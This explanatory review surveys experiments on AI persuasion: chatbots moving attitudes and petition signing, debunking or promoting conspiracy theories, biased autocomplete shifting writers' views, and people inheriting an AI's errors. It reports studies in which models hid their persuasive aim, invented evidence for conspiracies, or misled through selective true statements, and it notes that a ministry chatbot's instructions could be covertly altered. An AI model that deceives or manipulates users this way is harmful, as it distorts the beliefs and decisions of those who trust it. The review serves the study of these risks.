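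The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation behind the petition about 8 pence more from a bonus.

The researchers found no reliable correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the tactics raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

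With so few conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, especially since the strategies produced similar numbers of signatures. The correlations also compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so someone who changes her mind could still be more likely to act.

An exploratory analysis suggests why the two effects differed. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. Suppose one official opposes a rail line and another favours it but has left the approval unsigned for weeks. A chatbot might move the first from 20 to 29 on the scale, and he would still refuse. It might leave the second at 85 but get her to sign that afternoon. A study that measured only attitudes would miss the effect on the second official, even though only her action changed.

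For this reason, the effects in the Levers study and the contest with experts can't be converted into a number of changed decisions, and the methods that change attitudes most may not be the ones that change actions most. Petitions are also an imperfect guide to official decisions, since signing one takes a minute and commits the signer to very little.

### Models that nobody told to persuade

In all the experiments so far in this section, the researchers told the AI to persuade, but an official is more likely to ask a chatbot for background on a policy. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested both situations with American voters. Models instructed to argue one side moved attitudes by more than 10 points compared with models that had no such instructions. The models without instructions had no detectable effect, and the researchers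 could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. These models were not neutral, however. When the researchers gave dozens of models survey questions for voters, every model they scored leaned toward the Democrats.

An earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), suggests the opposite. It recruited 935 registered American voters, most of whom discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with a model for five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About a quarter of the initially neutral participants moved toward him. The researchers could not tell which feature of the conversations caused the shift. A model's lean may show more when it compares two candidates than when it discusses one policy. The result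 from Aldahoul and colleagues is therefore more relevant to policy advice.

Models use persuasive techniques without being told to, at least on a broad definition. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, most often an appeal to logic. By the same method, 63 percent of popular human replies on Reddit contained at least one. But the study counts giving a reason as a technique, and any useful adviser gives reasons. The simulated users also had no beliefs to change, so the study could not test whether the replies change people's minds.

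### What an adviser model would need

To persuade an official, a model would need to present relevant points she hasn't already considered, have enough of her attention to do so, and consistently favour one side. It would not need to be the largest model available or have much information about her. Most of its claims, though not all, would probably be true.

A record of helpful answers would make a model more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked with an AI assistant about questions they had answered with high confidence, and then about one on which they were mostly guessing. Assistants that had been helpful on the earlier questions were more persuasive on the last one. An official who tests a chatbot on her own subject and finds it reliable may therefore trust it more on subjects where she can't check its answers.

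A model can persuade without intending to. A reward model picks the reply with the highest predicted effect, whether or not anything in the system represents a wish to persuade. In nearly all of these experiments, the intention came from the people who wrote the instructions. Those instructions seem to matter a great deal on policy questions, because the same kind of model had a large effect when told to argue one side and no detectable effect otherwise. Users may not know which instructions a model has been given. In the petition experiments, the instructions also told the models to hide their aim, and anyone able to edit the instructions of a ministry's chatbot could give it similar ones without retraining it.

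## Can a conversation with an AI change firmly held beliefs?

People had no strong initial view on many of the policy questions in the experiments so far, which left room to persuade them. An official who has spent years forming a view of a foreign government starts with a firm one, as does someone who is sure that a secret plot killed President Kennedy. Psychologists have long treated conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people, as a standard example of beliefs that resist evidence. One common explanation is that such theories satisfy a need, such as the need for certainty or control, in which case facts should make little difference.

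### Answering the believer's own evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested another explanation, that earlier rebuttals had been too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard fact sheet may not address either person's reasons.

American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. The model then received each person's reasons and rating, with instructions to talk the person out of the belief. They exchanged messages for three rounds, or about eight minutes, starting with the model's response to the person's reasons. A control group chatted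 with the model about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is about a fifth of the starting level. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Most people therefore still leaned toward their theory, but less firmly.

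The researchers contacted the participants of the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since the end of the conversation. Even if everyone who didn't reply had fully returned to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect was far more durable than the political persuasion in the previous sections, where more than half of GPT-4o's effect disappeared within a month. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about politics, while few hear more about Kennedy's death in the following weeks.

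The conversations had clearly less effect than average on people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so the effect is only just distinguishable from zero. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a follow-up by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that the method also works on theories with deep religious and ethnic roots.

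The model seems to have relied on accurate information. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the claims evaluated as true and none as false. The most persuasive models in the Levers study were much less accurate, but they had to argue for whichever side the researchers assigned, while this model could draw on decades of published rebuttals.

The exact figures need some caution because *Science*, which published the article, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The accompanying summary still gives a fall of about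 20 percent that lasts two months, although individual estimates may change slightly from the original article. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Whether the facts do the work

In *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers divided 1,297 people among eight versions of the conversation to find out which part of it mattered. Belief still fell when the model announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, kept its answers concise, or offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that had no effect was the one in which the model tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

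This is better evidence that facts cause persuasion than the correlation between claims and persuasion in the contest with experts, because here the researchers removed the facts on purpose. It is still imperfect because a model that isn't allowed to mention evidence probably also changes its messages in other ways. With about 160 people per version, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences between the versions that worked.

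If facts are what change people's minds, it might not matter who seems to be presenting them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 participants talk to GPT-4o, but told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. Afterwards, only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21 percent suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

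*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories less when people knew they were talking to an AI. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among these people and by 13.8 points among people who thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have removed some of the harder people to persuade from the second group only, although the excluded people had started with similar beliefs.

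Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and that people may have grown warier of chatbots. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. That fits the finding in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. An AI label does not seem to be enough to protect people, since belief fell in both studies even when people knew they were talking to a machine.

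Chatbots face a harder test when an event is so recent that few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants already believed conspiracy theories about one of the two events. The chatbot could still reduce those beliefs. It supplied evidence, questioned people's reasoning, and acknowledged when too little was known to draw a conclusion.

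### When the model argues for the conspiracy

The same skill can be used to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who had named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In all but one experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

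One participant thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their confidence in this at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied made-up evidence. The participant's replies went from tentative worry to a call to stand up to people in power, and their confidence rose to 99. The researchers then told the participant that the AI might have lied, and in a second conversation GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, explaining for instance that the trails behind aircraft are contrails. The participant's confidence fell to 10. This was an extreme case, as only 7 percent of people in the first experiment moved 40 points or more toward a theory that the model was promoting.

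| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the amounts by which the model raised and lowered belief were not statistically different. The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. When the model argued against the theory, 16 percent of people moved 40 points or more, over twice as many as when it argued for it. But participants rated the misleading model higher for its arguments and for telling them something new, and their trust in AI grew more after talking to it. The researchers suggest that this model may have seemed friendlier because it supported an idea that participants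 already found partly credible.

Safeguards made a large difference with GPT-5.2 but not with GPT-4o. Standard GPT-4o promoted the theory in 97 percent of cases, as readily as the version without safeguards. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to mislead. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. This was partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory, but the rise was also smaller when it argued for the theory as instructed.

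Some of the effect remained even when only about 6 percent of the model's claims were clearly false. The researchers call this paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, for example by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out the context. Someone can therefore confirm that every claim is correct and still come away with a false belief.

The corrections worked well. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But people received the correction within minutes, along with a notice that the AI might have deceived them. Someone misled by a chatbot at work gets no such notice, and the experiments don't show whether a correction would work as well weeks later.

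People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Private belief, measured on a separate scale, had risen by more than 20 points. The researchers think people may worry about their reputation when they share something that could be false.

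### Voters who have already chosen

A preference for a candidate is harder to refute with evidence than a conspiracy theory, because it depends on the voter's values as well as on facts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on voters' preferences. Three concerned national elections, in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025, and the fourth concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side. They knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

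In an American experiment with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes of talking with a model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Voters in Canada and Poland also moved toward the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The shifts were much larger than researchers usually find for political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

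Still, 3.9 points is less than half the average effect in the Levers study, which asked about policies rather than a choice between two very familiar politicians. This is consistent with entrenched preferences being harder to change, but the two studies used different models, questions and countries. The 2024 conspiracy study provides better evidence, because the same procedure had a much smaller effect on people whose theory was central to their worldview. In both cases the entrenched group moved a little, and most of its members presumably did not change sides.

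The election experiments also cast doubt on whether telling a model to be truthful is a reliable safeguard. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models' facts were not always accurate, especially when arguing for right-wing positions, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth.

### An official with a settled view of an adversary

None of these experiments asked officials to judge a foreign state, so applying the results to officials who do is an inference. Suppose an analyst has believed for ten years that a neighbouring country's military exercises are a bluff, and is 90 percent sure. The results suggest that a chatbot that responded to her specific reasons might make her somewhat less sure but would seldom reverse her view. Even a small drop could matter if she needed to be at least 90 percent sure to advise against raising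 the alert level.

She might be harder to persuade than a conspiracy believer because the model would have less evidence to use. The researchers judged about nine in ten of the theories in the 2026 study false, and many had well-known rebuttals. But whether a government is bluffing may have no settled answer, and the best evidence may be secret. Without access to that evidence, a model could not easily supply the kind of counterevidence that worked in the experiments, even if she was wrong. Her knowledge of the subject might not protect her, since committed conspiracy believers often know a great deal about their theory too, and many of them still changed their ratings when the model addressed their evidence.

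A colleague who hasn't made up his mind is probably easier to sway, since the models raised belief about as easily as they lowered it among people who were unsure. A model set up to mislead him could do so without inventing anything, by listing real troop movements and speeches and leaving out that the same things happen every spring. If he is as careful about what he writes as the participants were about their posts, his written assessment may change less than his private opinion, though he might be less careful in a passing remark to the minister.

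## Does writing with a biased assistant change the writer's opinion?

In the conspiracy experiments, people's private beliefs changed more than what they were willing to post. With a writing assistant, the text changes first, and researchers test whether the writer's opinion changes too. As in the first section, they compare later survey answers from people who wrote with a one-sided assistant and people who wrote without one. The assistant in these experiments is a form of autocomplete that suggests how to continue a short piece on a disputed question. The writer can accept the suggestion or type something else, and the assistant never addresses her or asks her to agree with anything.

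### The first demonstration

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans on Prolific whether social media is good for society. They wanted a political topic that anyone could write about and on which views were not too entrenched. Each participant wrote at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post. About a third had no assistant, a third had one that favoured social media, and the rest had one that opposed it. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion from GPT-3 appeared. The researchers used hidden instructions to set which side the suggestions took. They had to repeat these instructions just before the writer's latest sentence, because the suggestions otherwise agreed with writers who argued strongly for the other side.

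Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. But on average, these writers wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model. The shift was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, so haste explains part of it. But it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

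The writers' opinions also changed, but less than their posts did. In the survey, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), while the posts had shifted by about 0.5. Judging the writers by their posts would therefore overestimate how much their opinions had changed.

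Few writers noticed that the assistant was biased. Only 10 percent of writers whose views matched its suggestions said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of writers whose views the suggestions contradicted.

The experiment left two gaps. Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the writing, to avoid committing people to a position. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, but the assistant had already influenced those answers. Random assignment makes this less serious, since the groups should have started out alike. The second gap, which matters more for understanding the effect, is that the experiment did not separate writing from reading. People might have changed their minds just as much if they had only read the suggested arguments.

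### Five more issues, and a comparison with reading

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addresses both gaps. It is by several of the same researchers and appeared in *Science Advances* in March. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people, and both were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their plans in advance.

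*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. A second group wrote alone. A third also wrote without autocomplete, but first read a list of the model's arguments. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to make the purpose harder to guess.

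People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots that openly argued for a policy had effects of about that size, although the issues and scales were too different for a close comparison. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view", and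 the assistant continued that it should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant shifted toward its side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them.

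Roughly 30 percent of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. Because these people chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start, but that probably doesn't explain the result. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so one would expect those who accepted none to be further from its position than average.

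### The failure of warnings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the task that the suggestions were biased, and told others straight after it. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who weren't warned. The researchers had expected the warnings to help, because similar ones had worked against misinformation. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiment split 1,097 people across four issues and several groups, so it could have missed a small reduction, but it should have detected a large one.

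Warnings do not seem to change how people treat the text either. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 669 people in the United Kingdom write a paragraph of opinion, then gave them an AI version to edit until it reflected their view. Some first had to acknowledge a warning, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. People who saw no warning edited the AI's paragraph 23 percent of the time. Those who saw one edited it no more often and were just as likely to prefer it to their own.

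This contrasts with conversation, where a chatbot persuades people less if they believe it is politically biased. A person talking to a chatbot can discount what it tells her as coming from an opponent, but a writer who reads a suggestion and then types her own sentence may see nothing in that sentence to discount. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues wonder whether a warning would work only if it appeared at the same moment as the biased suggestion.

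### How a suggestion could change an opinion

The experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, as Williams-Ceci told Dolan, but their results fit some explanations better than others.

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain good arguments. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that the arguments don't fully explain the shift. But the list also differed from the assistant in timing. Participants read it once, before they started, while the suggestions kept arriving as they decided what to say next, and so may have received more attention. The researchers became more cautious about the role of writing. In the preprint's abstract, they attributed part of the influence to people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, which beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*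 reproduces, they concluded only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence.

Another possibility is that writers come to regard the suggested words, and the opinion they express, as their own. The evidence for this is weak. People who accepted no suggested words also shifted their opinions, and suggestions tend to make writers feel less ownership of a text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an earlier study that found this loss of ownership, which was greater when the suggestions were paragraphs than when they were sentences.

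Writers may also want to be consistent. Someone who has just argued that testing is good for schools might report a matching opinion to avoid contradicting herself. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a contradiction cognitive dissonance, and they study it by having people write essays against their own views. In *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*, people who opposed a four-year bachelor's degree wrote in favour of one. The researchers induced dissonance by letting them refuse, since a person with no choice can blame the experimenter for what she wrote. Writers using autocomplete are also free to reject every suggestion. But if consistency were the main cause, telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased should have reduced the shift in their opinions, since it gave them an excuse for what they had written.

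The best explanation is that writers persuade themselves. The suggestion directs their attention to one side of the question, and they supply the reasons and examples. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Many described reading a suggestion before they had finished thinking, then considering whether they agreed with it instead of working out their own view. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but wrote about fake news and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion but argued against it, so their text still addressed the assistant's topic. The interviewees felt in control throughout because they could always change the wording, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

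Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in her essay were about four times as high. The odds that it appeared in text she had typed herself were 1.65 times as high. Some of this link may run the other way, because someone who starts writing about loneliness will get autocomplete suggestions about loneliness. But the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, and writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction and bullying, while writers with the favourable one devoted more to connections around the world.

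Self-persuasion can explain why people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions still changed their opinions, and why hardly anyone felt influenced. It also suggests why a warning might fail, because a writer can distrust a suggestion and still think about its topic. The evidence does not rule out consistency as a second cause, since sentences a writer composed herself could commit her to a view as easily as those she accepted from the assistant. None of these studies varied what writers thought about while keeping what they wrote the same.

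### From short essays to briefings

Participants in the 2023 study wrote for between four and five minutes on average, and those in all the experiments took the survey soon after writing. The shift in opinion might have faded by the next day, or it might grow with daily use. Researchers have also used judgement tasks to study whether an AI's bias still affects people after it stops helping them. The participants were online volunteers with little reason to care how their essays turned out, and some may have accepted suggested text just to finish sooner.

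The assistants were also much more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be. In the 2023 study, 86 percent of the complete sentences that judges checked supported the intended side. Ordinary assistants also change the opinions expressed in a text, but not always in the same direction. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, readers rated writers who had used Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 0-to-100 scales. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that, in essays on whether money buys happiness, heavy use of a language model raised the share that took no side by 68.9 percent. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's own rating, reasons or draft, so it had an opinion to amplify. Both results concern what readers find in the text, not what the writers believed afterwards.

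These studies offer little evidence about professional writers beyond one anecdote. One of the 19 people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed was a trained writer, who found that the suggestions almost never went in the right direction and typed fast to keep them from appearing. Skilled writers may well resist in this way, but one person is poor evidence for it, and an interview can't show whether that person's opinion changed. Röttger and colleagues expect that people might edit more carefully when their professional standing is at stake.

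Applying the findings to officials is therefore an inference. Suppose an official drafts a briefing on the rail line from the first section, and her assistant keeps suggesting sentences about travel times and new jobs. She knows the file, and her colleagues will correct a wrong figure, but they are less likely to notice that the draft barely mentions maintenance costs, which she never got round to considering. If she lists her main points before turning on the assistant, she can at least compare the draft with them. Naaman told Science News that he does this himself, although the experiments did not test whether it protects a writer's opinion.

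A minister who reads an AI-assisted briefing may be affected without using the assistant themselves. Röttger and colleagues showed some of the paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, and the AI-assisted ones moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than those written without AI. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs in which the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this little.

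## Does an AI's bias stay with people after the AI is gone?

The autocomplete studies measured opinions on disputed questions, where a shift in opinion is not necessarily a mistake. Tasks with correct answers allow a stricter test of inherited bias, because researchers can build a known error into the AI and see whether people keep making it after they stop using the AI.

### An error built into a diagnosis

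In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone practised on 12 samples and had to get at least five of the last six right.

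One group then saw the word "positive" or "negative" above each sample. The researchers had chosen these labels but presented them as an AI's recommendations. The labels were always right for five of the six mixtures of cells, and always wrong for samples with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones. That made 10 wrong labels out of 60 in the first two experiments. The task was easy, and a control group that classified the same samples without labels got about 94 percent of the 40/60 samples right.

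The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the wrong labels. The second, with 199 people from Prolific, added a phase in which both groups classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the third, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, and half of them started with it. The table shows how often each group misclassified the 40/60 samples.

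| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | 19% (with AI) | none |
| 1: control | 6% (alone) | none |
| 2: AI, then alone | 35% (with AI) | 18% (alone) |
| 2: control | 6% (alone) | 5% (alone) |
| 3: AI, then alone | 37% (with AI) | 33% (alone) |
| 3: alone, then AI | 7% (alone) | 37% (with AI) |

(The article's text gives slightly higher figures for the first experiment, equivalent to 22 and 7 percent.)

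In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still made its error more than three times as often as the control group after the AI was gone. They made almost no errors on the other samples, so they had not become careless. The unassisted phase also included five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gives no answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 in the control group. In the third experiment, the average was 3.7 for people who had already used the AI and 2.7 for people who had not yet used it.

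Working alone first did not protect people from the wrong labels, although the researchers had expected it to. People who had done well alone got 37 percent of the 40/60 samples wrong once the labels appeared, as many as those who had the labels from the start. The order did matter for the unassisted work, where people misclassified 7 percent of these samples if they had not yet seen the AI's labels and 33 percent if they had.

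Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough either. In the third experiment, 81 percent of participants said they had noticed some, but a person can know that an AI is sometimes wrong without knowing which cases it gets wrong.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels, or that they may have learned a new rule from the labels. Errors halved in the second experiment, which fits the first explanation. But in the third experiment errors did not fall significantly when the AI was switched off, and in both experiments the bias spread to the evenly mixed samples. Those results fit a learned rule better. Participants probably also differed widely. The standard deviation around the 33 percent average was 38 points, which suggests that some participants made the error almost every time and many hardly ever did.

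### From people to a model and back

The researchers in those experiments invented the error, but real systems often learn their errors from human judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tracked a small bias from one group of people into a model, and from the model into another group.

The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. The model classified 65 percent of new sets as sad, though again only half were sadder.

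The model amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63 percent of them correct. Suppose a model can learn nothing useful from the faces, and 53 of every 100 answers in its training data are "sad". It will match the most answers by saying "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the model on random answers with the same 3-point lean toward "sad", and it answered "sad" every time. When they instead trained it on nearly perfect answers with that lean, its bias stayed at 3 points.

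In the last step, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces. After each judgement, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. The researchers focused on the initial judgements because people couldn't have copied those from the model's answer. Before working with the model, these people had answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With the model, their initial judgements were "sad" 50.7 percent of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4 percent in the last. The lean toward "sad" had grown from 3 points in the first group to 11 points in these people, who never met that group.

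For comparison, the researchers replaced the model with people. A second group saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "sad" 55 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. Other participants then saw the second group's answers, and their own judgements did not become detectably more biased. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers came from an AI or from people.

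| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" judgements (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 |
| Humans | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| Humans | Human | 11% | 0.9 (not significant) |

The human answers leaned only about 5 points toward "sad", while the model's leaned 15, so participants had less bias to learn from the humans. The comparison therefore can't rule out that people learn bias from each other. When participants believed the model's answers came from a person, they still learned some of the bias.

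The table also suggests that giving way to an AI and learning from it are partly separate. People changed their answers about equally often when they believed they were dealing with an AI, but they became less than half as biased when the answers really came from humans. An office that recorded only how often its staff accepted an AI's suggestions could therefore be wrong about how much the AI was changing their own judgement.

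Most of these measurements don't show that the bias lasts, because people kept seeing the model's answers between judgements. A separate experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, came closer to showing this. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85 percent of the images showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32 percent of trials before seeing these images, and in 38 percent afterwards, when the images were no longer on screen. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

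### Replications and extensions

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tissue task with 86 medical students. Students with the AI misclassified 35 percent of the 40/60 samples while it was on and 26 percent after it was gone, compared with 1 percent in the control group in both phases. The AI group also classified 76 percent of the evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 39 percent in the control group. The students were misled even though they might be expected to take a diagnosis more seriously than online volunteers do. Their medical knowledge could not help them because the disease was invented and the rule was only to compare two colours.

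The AI also had a small lasting benefit. On the samples it had labelled correctly, students who had used it made almost no errors afterwards, while the control group got about 2 percent wrong. Glickman and Sharot found a similar benefit in a task where people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People seem to learn from an AI both when it is right and when it is wrong.

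*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with the tissue task. In the first, telling students that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong reduced errors while the AI was on, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly afterwards. In the second, with 198 people, half read that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. After the AI was gone, those people made the AI's error about 14 percent of the time, roughly half as often as people who had not read the warning. Neither warning significantly reduced the spread of the bias to evenly mixed samples. The third experiment added a control group that never had the AI. People who had been warned and had used the AI still made more errors than that group.

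This partial success contrasts with the autocomplete studies, where warnings had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that people who distrust a label on a tissue sample can check it by looking at the cells, while writers have nothing comparable to check a suggestion about the death penalty against.

Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI's predictions unintentionally began to make decisions differently. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had worked out the criteria behind the predictions and adopted them. A case study of one group is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, but this one is more relevant to professionals than a study of students sorting coloured squares.

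None of the AIs in these experiments was a language model. A chatbot usually gives reasons for its answer, which might help people spot a mistake but might also make a wrong rule easier to remember. The autocomplete experiments did use language models, but only on questions of opinion.

The second gap is how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but participants worked without the AI in the same session as they had used it, and one of the 2026 experiments took about 14 minutes in total. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a longer break from the AI, and Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts. It may fade, as most of the effect of persuasive conversations did within months. But it could also persist in someone who keeps classifying samples by the wrong rule, because they practise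 it every day.

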